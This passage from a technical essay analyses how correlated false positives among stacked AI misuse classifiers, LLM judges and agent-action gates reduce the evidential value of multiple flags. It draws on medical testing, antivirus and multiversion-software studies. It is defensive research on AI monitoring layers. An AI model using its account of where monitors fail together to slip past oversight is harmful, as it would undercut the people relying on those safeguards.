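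If the two false positive rates are equal, the second flag's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/φ, because the conditional false positive rate is at least φ and the second classifier can flag at most 100% of the harmful requests that reach it. At a φ of 0.3, the ratio is at most 3.3, however accurate each classifier is alone. Making both classifiers stricter still helps because the first one passes on fewer false positives, but it barely raises the second flag's likelihood ratio unless φ also falls.

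Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, write that a two-stage cascade multiplies its scorers' likelihood ratios but "collapses to one stage once the scorers' errors correlate". That overstates the effect of partial correlation. At a φ of 0.3, the second classifier still clears 70% of the first one's false positives, which cuts a reviewer's queue from 1,009 requests to about 309, though 97% of those are benign.

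Correlation matters more when classifiers rarely make errors. Gorbett and colleagues find that the correlation term is often small compared with the product of the error rates, and that pairing models from different families hardly reduces the number of false claims both accept, but their models make errors often. With a false positive rate of 30% and a φ of 0.3, the product is 9% and the correlation term adds 6.3 percentage points. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same φ, the correlation term is 300 times the product. The two terms are equal when φ is about the same size as the false positive rate *f*, so the lower *f* is, the less correlation it takes for the correlation term to exceed the product.

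### A higher prevalence threshold for the second classifier

The prevalence threshold, where the PPV curve bends, rises when the likelihood ratio falls. At a φ of 0.3, the second classifier's likelihood ratio on requests the first has flagged is 3.0 instead of 900, so its threshold rises from 3.2% to 1 / (1 + √3.0), or about 37%.

When false positives are correlated, a second flag raises the probability of harm only from 0.9% to 2.6%, which is still far below the threshold. Correlation lowers the likelihood ratio, which reduces the probability of harm after two flags and raises the level needed to reach the bend.

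The curve is also less steep below the threshold, with a slope near zero prevalence of about 3 instead of 900.

### Repeated tests in medicine

Doctors have measured how much PPV falls when two tests share false positives. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from adults in Oxford with bowel symptoms who twice took the same stool test for traces of blood, which can be a sign of colorectal cancer. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again. The second test was positive for 49% of people with a first false positive, compared with 8.5% of everyone without cancer. The researchers calculate a φ of 0.48.

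One positive gave a PPV of 6.5% in this group. If the errors had been independent, a second positive would have raised it to about 39%, but only 11% of the people with two positives had cancer (8 of 71). The PPV is imprecise because the group included only ten cancers, but the evidence that false positives recur is much stronger.

Two different tests can still produce correlated false positives. In *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994) measured a thyroid hormone and its free fraction in the blood of 441 healthy people and 112 people with an underactive thyroid. Each test alone had a specificity of about 95%. If false positives were independent, about 0.2% of healthy people would test positive on both, but 1.4% did. This lowered the specificity of requiring two positives by only about one percentage point, but with 81 healthy people for every patient,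 it cut the PPV after two positives from 73.5% to 35.1%. The 95% range around the lower figure is wide, from 22.6% to 62.4%, because 1.4% of 441 is only about six people.

Chiecchio and colleagues also tried to predict the PPV from the correlation between the two hormone levels, which was 0.28 among healthy people. They assumed the levels followed a two-variable normal distribution and got a PPV of 51%, still well above the measured figure. They say the estimate was too high because an average correlation across all healthy people didn't describe the extreme values, where the cut-offs lie.

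The same mistake is easy to make with classifiers that produce a score, because the correlation between scores is not φ. Suppose two classifiers' scores on benign requests are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and each classifier flags the top 0.1%. The second then flags about 5% of the first one's false positives, so φ is only about 0.05. But the normal model can understate how often extreme scores coincide, as the thyroid data show. An operator therefore needs to calculate φ from the flags themselves, at the cut-offs in use.

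### Correlated detections

Harmful requests have a φ of their own, and under the all-must-flag rule a positive one helps. If each classifier has sensitivity *s*, the probability that both flag a harmful request is

*s*² + φ*s*(1 − *s*),

using the φ for harmful requests. Independence gives *s*², and a φ of 1 gives *s*, in which case the second classifier loses none of the harmful requests that the first one caught.

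Some dependence of this kind is likely because some cases are easier to detect than others. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of intestinal parasites. A severely infected person has more parasites, which makes the infection easier to detect under a microscope, and any other test that responds to severity will also tend to be positive. Similarly, two misuse classifiers may both catch a blatant request for a weapon and miss a carefully disguised one.

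In the thyroid study, 51.6% of patients would have tested positive on both tests if the results were independent, but 61.7% did. Correlation can increase double positives more when classifiers are weak. The safety classifier that catches 40% of unsafe items would flag 16% of them twice if its detections were independent, but 28% at a φ of 0.5. With four flags, 2.6% of harmful requests would be flagged every time under independence, compared with 40% under complete dependence.

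These gains do little to offset shared false positives. For two equally accurate classifiers, correlated detections can multiply the odds of harm after two flags by at most 1/*s*, which is 1.1 at a sensitivity of 0.9 and 2.5 at 0.4. Correlated false positives can divide those odds by up to 1/*f*, or 1,000 in the example. When φ is 0.3 among benign requests, making detections completely dependent raises the PPV only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

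In the last row of the first table, only the false positives are correlated. The second classifier repeats every false positive but misses a tenth of the harmful requests, so the PPV falls slightly below the 0.9% that one flag gives. Fanshawe and colleagues say in their review that requiring two positives usually raises PPV, but may not when the tests are highly correlated and the strength of the correlation differs between people with and without the disease.

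Under the any-flag rule the effects reverse, so shared false positives reduce the total number of false alarms, while shared misses let more harm through. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) explains this for livestock tests. With a φ of 0.3 among both harmful and harmless requests, two classifiers from the running example would falsely flag about 1,700 requests instead of 2,000, but on average would miss 0.37 harmful requests out of ten instead of 0.1. Correlated misses are therefore the main concern for an operator using two classifiers to block dangerous answers, while correlated false positives are the main concern for one using them to justify closing an account.

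### Bounds when φ is unknown

Without any information about φ, the individual error rates still limit the rate of shared false positives:

max(0, *f*₁ + *f*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both flag | benign) ≤ min(*f*₁, *f*₂).

The rate at which two classifiers both flag the same benign input can be as low as zero if their individual false positive rates add up to less than 100%. It is highest when the classifier with fewer false positives shares all of them with the other. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims, but the true figure could be as high as 5%.

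If two classifiers each have a false positive rate of 0.1%, their joint false positive rate can be up to a thousand times what it would be if their errors were independent. The PPV after two flags in the running example could therefore be anywhere from 0.8% to 100%, and the published accuracy of each classifier can't narrow that range.

φ can range from about −0.001 to 1. It can't fall far below zero because independent classifiers already share only one false positive per million requests. An operator who assumes independence can therefore underestimate the PPV only slightly, but can overestimate it by a lot.

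If the false positive rates differ, φ can't reach 1. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum, for *f*₁ no larger than *f*₂, as

√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₂) / (*f*₂(1 − *f*₁))).

For false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, the maximum φ is 0.31. At that value, every false positive from the stricter classifier would also be a false positive from the looser one, whereas two classifiers with equal rates and the same φ would share about a third of their false positives. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide φ by its maximum when they compare pairs. For the two HIV tests, the maximum is 0.69, so their φ of 0.50 is 73% of the maximum.

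Two classifiers can never share more false positives than the stricter one produces, so also requiring a flag from a stricter second classifier always removes some of the first one's false positives. If the first has a false positive rate of 1% and the second 0.1%, the second will repeat at most a tenth of the first one's false positives.

### Why more flags may not help

Balayla's formula for *n* positives uses *f*ⁿ as the probability that a benign request gets all *n*. When errors are correlated, φ corrects that probability for two flags but not for three or more, because φ describes only pairs of classifiers. Two simple models with the same φ show how much the results can differ.

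The first is a common-cause model, in which every classifier flags the same set of benign requests. Suppose this set makes up 0.03% of benign requests, or 300 in the million, perhaps because they contain chemical terms that all the classifiers associate with weapons. The classifiers flag the remaining benign requests independently at a rate of 0.07%. Each classifier then has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and any two have a φ of almost exactly 0.3. Suppose also that every classifier catches the same nine of the ten harmful requests.

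After two flags, nearly all the remaining false positives belong to the 300, and further flags can't remove them. The PPV can never exceed 9/309, or 2.9%. In general,

highest possible odds of harm = prior odds × (share of harmful requests always flagged / share of benign requests always flagged).

Even if every classifier caught all ten harmful requests, the PPV would not rise above 3.2%. For the PPV to exceed 50% when nine are caught, the classifiers would have to share fewer than nine permanent false positives in the million requests.

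This is an extreme form of dependence. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) shows that a hidden yes-or-no factor with a very strong effect on both tests produces the largest possible covariance. It also finds that ignoring dependence usually causes only a small bias, even when the hidden factor has a moderate effect. But that result concerns statistical models fitted to research data, such as a study of childhood tuberculosis, and doesn't show that the bias in PPV is small when only one case in 100,000 is positive.

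The second is a beta-binomial model, in which each benign request has its own probability of being flagged, drawn from a continuous beta distribution. Once that probability is fixed, the verdicts on the request are independent. The distribution has parameters *a* and *b*, its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and φ is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). A mean of 0.001 and a φ of 0.3 give *a* = 0.00233 and *b* = 2.331.

After *n* flags on a benign request, the probability of another is

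(*a* + *n*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

A benign request that has received every earlier flag has a 30% chance of getting the second flag, a 46% chance of getting the third and a 79% chance of getting the tenth. The chance rises because the benign requests that remain are increasingly the ones that trigger almost any classifier. If each harmful request still has an independent 90% chance of getting each flag, the PPV is 5.0% after three flags and peaks at 34% after 21. By then, only 1.1 of the ten harmful requests remain on average, along with 2.1 benign ones. The PPV falls from the 22nd flag onwards because a remaining benign request is then more likely than a remaining harmful one to get the next flag.

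The peak depends on treating the verdicts on harmful requests as independent. The next table combines each model of benign requests with two assumptions about the ten harmful ones. All classifiers catch the same nine under "fixed", while each classifier has a separate 90% chance of catching each of the ten under "independent".

| Flags | Common cause, fixed | Common cause, independent | Beta-binomial, fixed | Beta-binomial, independent |
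|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 45% | 24% |
| 21 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 81% | 34% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 0.02% | 97% | 15% |

All four columns have the same sensitivity, false positive rate and φ among benign requests, and their PPVs are nearly equal after two flags. After 50 flags, the PPVs range from 0.02% to 97%. An operator therefore can't use measurements on pairs of classifiers to determine how much a tenth flag changes the PPV. The change depends on whether some benign requests trigger every classifier, and on whether the classifiers keep catching the same harmful requests.

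*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that requiring more hits before a system flags a person also misses more real targets, so PPV may level off or rise more slowly than expected. PPV can even fall if false positives are correlated.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same kind of reversal in police line-ups. In its example, the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before any witness sees the line-up. In an unbiased line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is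 lower with ten than with three.

A long run of identifications is unlikely in a fair line-up even when the suspect is guilty, because witnesses often fail to recognise the culprit. It is much more likely in a biased line-up, so the longer the run, the more strongly it suggests bias. Similarly, when many classifiers that each miss many harmful requests all flag the same text, something in the text may be triggering them all. Further flags can lower the probability of harm only if the classifiers flag some benign requests more reliably than they flag harmful ones. Gunn and colleagues also show that if the faulty test still distinguishes slightly between the two hypotheses, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again.

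Panels of correlated language models can be unanimously wrong far more often than independence predicts. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 among the simulation's underlying variables, that rises to about one in 2,000, and with 0.5 to about one in 66.

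Real language models show a similar excess. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Either a fixed group of items that mislead every judge or a gradual spread in difficulty would produce this pattern, so the count doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth. The judges did share a bias toward the label "contradiction", which accounted for about half of their errors on those 51 items but was correct for only 16.5% of the items in the test.

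## How shared training data makes classifiers err together

Two classifiers may flag the same benign request because they share something, such as training examples or an underlying model. They may also flag it because it looks so much like a harmful request that it would mislead almost any classifier. New training data can remove an error that came from shared data, but it does little to fix the second kind of error.

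### What two classifiers can share

The most direct link between two classifiers' errors is a shared set of labelled examples. Developers train a classifier on requests that people or models have labelled as harmful or benign, and some of those labels are wrong. Suppose a public dataset labels a nursing student's question about the toxic dose of paracetamol as harmful. If two companies train on that dataset, both classifiers may learn to flag questions about toxic doses, including those from pharmacists and worried parents.

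Two classifiers can also have the same gap in their training data without sharing any examples. Many developers write a policy that lists what users may not ask for, then have a language model generate training examples from it. If the policy forbids help with growing dangerous bacteria but doesn't mention ordinary microbiology, two datasets generated separately from it may both lack benign questions about growing bacteria. Both classifiers may then flag a teacher who asks how to prepare agar plates for a school lesson.

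Developers sometimes use distillation, which means training one classifier to reproduce another's scores, usually because a small model is cheaper to run than the large one it imitates. The small model tends to learn the large model's false positives along with its correct classifications, so a flag from each is close to one flag counted twice. But the copying can be incomplete. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model, so it can't have copied every mistake.

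The antivirus industry offers a precedent. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab described a test in which it marked ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, a service that shows many vendors' verdicts on a file. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other vendors were flagging the files too. Kaspersky was complaining at the time that rivals copied its verdicts, and some of their software may have flagged the files by its own rules. Still, anyone counting verdicts could have mistaken Kaspersky's deliberate errors for agreement among 15 companies.

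A common base model is harder to avoid, because developers rarely train a classifier from nothing. They usually take a general model already trained on a huge body of text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller set of labelled requests. If the base model strongly associates ammonium nitrate with bombs, two classifiers built on it may both flag a farmer's question about storing fertiliser, even if their fine-tuning data had nothing in common.

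Developers can also introduce shared errors after training, when they choose cut-offs. Suppose two developers each set a cut-off so that their classifier flags 0.1% of the benign requests in the same public benchmark, and the benchmark contains almost no chemistry. Neither developer finds out that its cut-off is far too low for chemistry questions, so both classifiers flag too many harmless ones. Debugging against the benchmark makes this worse, because developers fix only the false positives it exposes.

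### Requests that are hard for everyone

A classifier that relies heavily on wording may flag "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, regardless of its training data. Other benign requests are hard to classify because the text doesn't contain the deciding fact. A safety engineer and a saboteur could type the same question about disabling a gas detector.

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why this might work less well than duplicating hardware. Hardware parts wear out independently, but faults in a program's design need not cause independent failures.

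Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that teams working in isolation can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen classifier, built separately to the same specification, flags a particular benign request. If θ averages *f* across benign requests, two such classifiers both flag a benign request with probability *f*² plus the variance of θ. The same formula applies to two random draws from one language-model judge, but here the verdicts come from different classifiers, possibly from different companies.

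Even a small group of hard requests can make the variance large enough to matter. Suppose 2,000 of the million requests in the running example are benign but look dangerous, and each classifier has a 20% chance of flagging any one of them and a 0.06% chance of flagging any other benign request. Each classifier still has about 1,000 false positives, but about 80 requests get a false flag from both, instead of one. φ is only about 0.08, yet the PPV after two flags falls from 89% to 9%.

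If the two classifiers come from different kinds of development, each kind has its own θ, and the covariance of the two θs replaces the variance of θ. The covariance is zero if the requests that are hard for one kind are no harder than average for the other, and negative if they are easier than average. Difficulty therefore causes positively correlated errors only when the same requests are hard for both classifiers, which may well not be the case for a list of forbidden patterns and a language model.

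Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this on real programs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine separately wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

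The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Correlation varied widely between pairs of programs, so an average across a panel would hide the extremes. One Irvine program failed on 936 of the million tests, a rate close to the example classifier's false positive rate. A Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and the Irvine program failed on all of those too, although independence predicts less than one shared failure. Their φ is 0.59, the highest possible with those failure rates. Another Irvine program failed on 260 tests, none of which any of the nine Virginia programs failed.

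The shared faults were subtle mistakes in reasoning. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They gave each program a different acceptance test so that one set of cases wouldn't filter out the common faults in all of them.

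The experiment shows that programs can fail together without anyone copying code. It is weaker evidence that difficulty alone caused the shared failures, because the students worked from one specification, received the same 15 sample cases and had all taken university courses in mathematics and computing. Their similar education resembles the shared training data of classifiers. Knight and Leveson also caution that their result comes from a single application and may not extend to others.

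Moderation models show a similar pattern of difficulty. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran six general-purpose language models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, including XSTest, which has benign prompts written to look harmful. All six models flagged a larger share of these prompts than of the benign items in ToxiChat, a set of chatbot dialogues. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 28% in XSTest and 6% in ToxiChat, and Gemma-2-9B flagged 34% and 7%. Even if these two models' verdicts were independent within each benchmark, pooling equal numbers of benign items from the two benchmarks would produce a φ of about 0.10, only because XSTest is harder.

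One shared false positive is weak evidence that two classifiers' errors have a common cause. Hu gives the example of a benchmark item in which a person writes that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged it, but Llama flagged 94% of the benchmark's benign items and Mistral 61%, so they would both flag 57% of them even if their errors were independent.

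### Models from the same family and from different ones

Models from the same family err together more often than models from different families, as they should if shared training data causes shared errors. The gap is smaller than one might expect, though.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had language models check whether product descriptions supported statements about a product, such as its colour or material. They tested 21 judge configurations, using seven models from different companies with three prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same family and 0.34 between configurations from different families.

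This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of shared training data, because each "family" was one model answering three different prompts, so its members shared everything except the wording of their instructions. It does show that rewording a prompt adds little independent evidence, and that even a different company's model is only partly independent. The correlations may also be too low. For 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label because the panel's majority agreed with it, so any mistake that most judges shared with that label went uncounted.

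In the running example, the PPV after two flags is 1.5% when φ is 0.53 and 2.3% when φ is 0.34. If these correlations held for strict misuse classifiers, switching to another vendor would remove more than a third of the shared false positives, but nearly all double flags would still be false positives.

Gorbett and colleagues make a better comparison, because each of their model families contains different models. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. With one training method, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With another, the averages were 0.42 and 0.35. The correlation is therefore lower between classifiers built on different families, but most of it remains.

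*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71, to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the smaller leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on the larger one, where it would give 13%.

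On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for developer and architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, while a shared developer added only 2.2.

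Random guessing is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would agree on them more often than chance. The figures also don't transfer directly to misuse classifiers. A classifier has only two verdicts, so two classifiers that are both wrong about a benign request always give the same wrong answer. PPV depends on how often they are wrong on the same request, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

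Goel and colleagues use a similarity score that is closer to what an operator needs because it measures agreement beyond what two models' accuracies would produce by chance. For two yes-or-no classifiers with equal error rates, the score equals φ when computed from their verdicts rather than their probabilities. Goel and colleagues also find that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. However, their chance baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question, so differences in difficulty between questions also raise the score.

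Better models might share more errors without sharing more training data, for two reasons. Very accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated among the hard ones. And if the benchmark's answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and be scored as making the same mistake. Increasing overlap in training data could also produce this trend.

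Buying from different vendors also doesn't guarantee getting different models. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. An operator who bought classifiers from two such companies could be paying twice for nearly the same verdicts.

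Classifiers can make the same errors even when they are trained on separate data. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that safeguards with almost no training data in common may all depend on the model they protect. An input that pushes that model out of its usual behaviour can mislead both a filter based on its word probabilities and a detector based on its activations.

### Why a correlation doesn't reveal its cause

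In the running example, two classifiers with a φ of 0.3 share about 300 false positives. Those 300 requests might resemble mislabeled examples in a dataset both developers used, or they might be requests that no classifier could judge correctly from the text alone. The verdict counts would be the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them could distinguish the two.

More classifiers help only if some of them don't share the suspected cause. A common approach is to estimate each item's difficulty from how other classifiers handle it, then check how much correlation remains among items of similar difficulty. But if those other classifiers learned from the same bad labels, the affected requests will look difficult, and the analysis will attribute errors that came from the data to difficulty. A crude measure of difficulty can lead to the opposite mistake, because some of the remaining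 correlation will still be due to difficulty.

Published estimates of difficulty's contribution vary accordingly. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among most of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. In Yang's study of gates for AI agents' actions, difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the correlation between language-model judges, depending on how difficulty was measured and how a miss was defined. Yang concludes that the share can't be identified from the data.

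### How training overlap hides shared errors

Overlap between training and test data is a separate problem because it makes classifiers look more reliable than they are. Hu tested four dedicated moderation models, known as guards. Two of them, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps the benchmarks of the same names, so Hu reports results with and without documented overlap.

The comparison uses calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Without the two combinations of guard and benchmark that had documented overlap, the guards averaged 0.13. Averaging Hu's figures for all 24 combinations gives about 0.125, so the overlap makes the guards look slightly better. The effect is small partly because so few combinations had documented overlap. Either way, the guards did better than the general-purpose models, which averaged 0.205.

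Overlap can distort a test's results far more when the test is used to measure shared errors. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 benign requests, 50 of them wrongly labeled as harmful, and two classifiers have learned the same wrong labels. Each flags those 50, plus 50 other benign requests that the other doesn't flag. The true false positive rate is 0.1% for each classifier, and φ is about 0.5. But because the 50 shared mistakes are scored as correct detections, the measured false positive rate is 0.05% and the measured φ is about zero. The second flag therefore looks like strong, independent evidence when it adds very little.

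More test data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. The evaluators need fresh labels from people who didn't label the training data, and who preferably see more context than the classifiers did. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 items, and their labels closely matched the benchmark labels overall, though less so on Aegis. Such a check can find careless labels, but it could miss systematic errors that the relabelling models share with the classifiers.

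### Experiments that vary the overlap

Researchers can separate the effects of shared data from those of shared difficulty by changing the data while keeping the task and the type of model the same. A few studies have come close to doing this.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, trained sets of two or three simple models on records about people, such as census data. The models in a set learned either from exactly the same people or from separate random samples of the same size. The researchers divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. This ratio was usually higher when the models shared their training sample, but the error rates were nearly identical, so an operator looking only at accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

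The effect wasn't consistent, and in some cases separate samples produced at least as many joint failures as shared ones. The gap between shared and separate samples also closed as the samples grew. Two large samples from one source contain much the same information, so models trained on them learn similar things. Two classifiers may therefore pick up the same mistakes from a common source even if they share few or no training examples. The models in each set also had different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, whereas two misuse classifiers usually have the same task.

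Bommasani and colleagues expected a shared base model to increase joint failures too, but the results were mixed. In image tests, models trained from scratch on one dataset of celebrity faces failed together more than models built on CLIP, a general vision model. They suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned quirks of that dataset, which CLIP's much broader training helped avoid. Among models with the same base, those that only added a simple final layer to the unchanged base failed together more than those that fine-tuned all of it.

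In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) come closest to testing the effect of shared training data in language models. They fine-tuned 20 versions of Qwen2.5-7B on four separate parts of one instruction dataset. They also varied the length of training, the random seed and the capacity of the adapter, a small set of added weights that the training adjusts. They tested every version on 15,361 knowledge and mathematics questions. Correlations between versions ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Training on the same part of the dataset raised the correlation by only 0.010, while a difference in adapter capacity lowered it by 0.022.

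The result suggests that two classifiers fine-tuned from one base model on different parts of one dataset would make very similar errors. It doesn't show that training data is unimportant, because the 20 versions still had most of their training data in common. They all started from the same base model, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and the four parts came from a single dataset.

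The correlation also depended on the task. In a smaller set of five models, Yang and Chen found that it was 0.94 on multiple-choice knowledge questions but 0.40 on mathematics problems that required a written answer. A correlation from a general benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for one measured between misuse classifiers on benign requests.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) finds that two models' errors become less correlated as their training methods diverge. The differences it tests range from a new random starting point to a different dataset. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that standard training often fails to make models diverse without deliberate intervention, although diversity is possible in principle.

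No published study appears to have varied training overlap for misuse classifiers and measured their shared false positives. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) offers a suitable method, although it compares models' internal representations rather than their errors. Two models train on datasets that share a chosen fraction of the examples in every category, so the overlap can range from zero to 100% without changing the mix of categories.

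Researchers could fine-tune pairs of misuse classifiers from the same base model on training sets of equal size that overlap by 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They would use separate data to set each classifier's cut-off at a false positive rate of 0.1%, then measure the correlation between the pair's false positives (φ) on fresh benign requests. At zero overlap, φ would still reflect how difficult some requests are for both classifiers, as well as their shared base model and data source. Any increase above that value would come from sharing examples. Repeating the experiment with two base models, and with examples from two independent sources, would show how much of the zero-overlap value comes from the shared base model and how much from the shared source.

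A further version could test the effect of wrong labels. The researchers would take a recognisable group of benign requests, such as questions about toxic doses, and mislabel some of them as misuse in the training data. Both classifiers would train on the wrong labels in some pairs, and only one would in the rest. If wrong labels cause shared false positives, the two classifiers should both flag a new question about toxic doses far more often in the pairs that share the wrong labels.

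The test set would have to be large. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, 100,000 benign requests give only about 100 false positives from the first classifier. If the second classifier also flags 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 22% to 40%. That is precise enough to detect a large effect of training data overlap, but not a rise of a few percentage points. Detecting a rise that small would take several independently trained pairs and probably millions of requests.

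An operator could use the result to decide whether to pay for a classifier with separate training data. Suppose φ is 0.30 when the training data overlap completely. If φ is still 0.25 with no overlap, separate data would raise the PPV after two flags in the running example only from 2.6% to 3.1%. The money would then be better spent on giving the second classifier different information, such as the rest of the conversation. If φ instead falls to 0.01 with no overlap, the PPV would rise to 42%.

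## Measured correlation in stacks of safeguards and judges

Several research groups have run two or more safeguards on the same inputs and compared how often they erred together with what would be expected if their errors were independent. Most counted misses, because developers usually stack safeguards to stop attacks. PPV after several flags depends mainly on false positives, and there is much less published evidence on those. Some studies report counts of shared false positives but not the correlation, which readers can calculate from the counts.

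### Pairs that flag the same benign cases

Yang's study of gates for AI agents is one of the few that directly measure shared false positives. A gate checks each action an agent proposes, such as a shell command, before the action runs. Yang tested a layer of 174 hand-written text rules and several language-model judges on 1,119 labelled actions. The correct verdict was "block" for 560 actions, "allow" for 379, and only a warning for the other 180, which Yang left out of the error counts.

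The paper is mainly about misses, but an appendix reports an overlap in false alarms. On 246 of the benign actions, the rule layer and a DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, six of them on the same actions. If their errors were independent, they would share about one. The correlation between their false positives (φ) is 0.305. All six actions were harmless commands that looked like attempts to smuggle data out or probe a network. They came from a group of 58 benign cases where the DeepSeek judge raised 13 of its 17 false alarms, so part of the correlation may come from pooling hard cases with easy ones. The rule layer shared at most one false alarm with each of the other four judges.

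The same two gates' misses were almost uncorrelated (φ = 0.06 on 431 actions they should have blocked), but their false positives were correlated. The judge flagged 7% of benign actions overall and 35% of those the rule layer had wrongly flagged, so a judge flag that followed a rule-layer flag was only about a fifth as strong as the judge's overall false positive rate implied. An operator who measured only misses would have concluded that the gates were nearly independent.

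Suppose the two classifiers in the running example had this φ of 0.305. The conditional false positive rate would be 0.001 + 0.305 × 0.999, or about 0.306. Of the first classifier's 1,000 false positives, 306 would get a second flag, and the PPV after two flags would be 2.6% instead of 89%.

This is only an illustration because Yang's gates raised false alarms about seventy times as often as the example's classifiers, and φ could be quite different at a stricter cut-off. The sample is also small. The judge repeated six of the rule layer's 17 false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval for that fraction runs from 14% to 62%, which would put the PPV between about 1% and 5%. Even if the judge had repeated none of the 17, its conditional false positive rate could still have been nearly 20%.

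Yang's counts for the 379 benign actions show that a single judge's false positive rate can be unstable. In the main collection, the Claude models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku raised 16, 4 and 18 false alarms, or between 1% and 5%. When Yang repeated the test with the model versions fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 76. In an earlier run, which its operator had recorded as using the same version, the judge had raised 6. The two runs differed in their instructions, batch sizes and the way the judge received the cases. The likelihood ratio of a Sonnet flag was about 59 in the earlier run and about 5 in the later one. Yang gives these counts for each judge separately, so they don't show how often two judges flag the same benign action.

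Requiring agreement worked much better for detectors of synthetic images. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran five detectors on 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 200 real photographs. Requiring at least two detectors to agree reduced the false positive rate from 28% to 2%, while recall fell only from 98% to 91.5%.

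The 28% is the share of real photographs that at least one of the five detectors flagged, not the false positive rate of any one detector. One detector flagged 19% of the photographs, another flagged 11%, and the other three flagged none. Requiring a second flag therefore lowers the false positive rate from 19% or 11% to 2%, which is a smaller drop than the one from 28% but still large.

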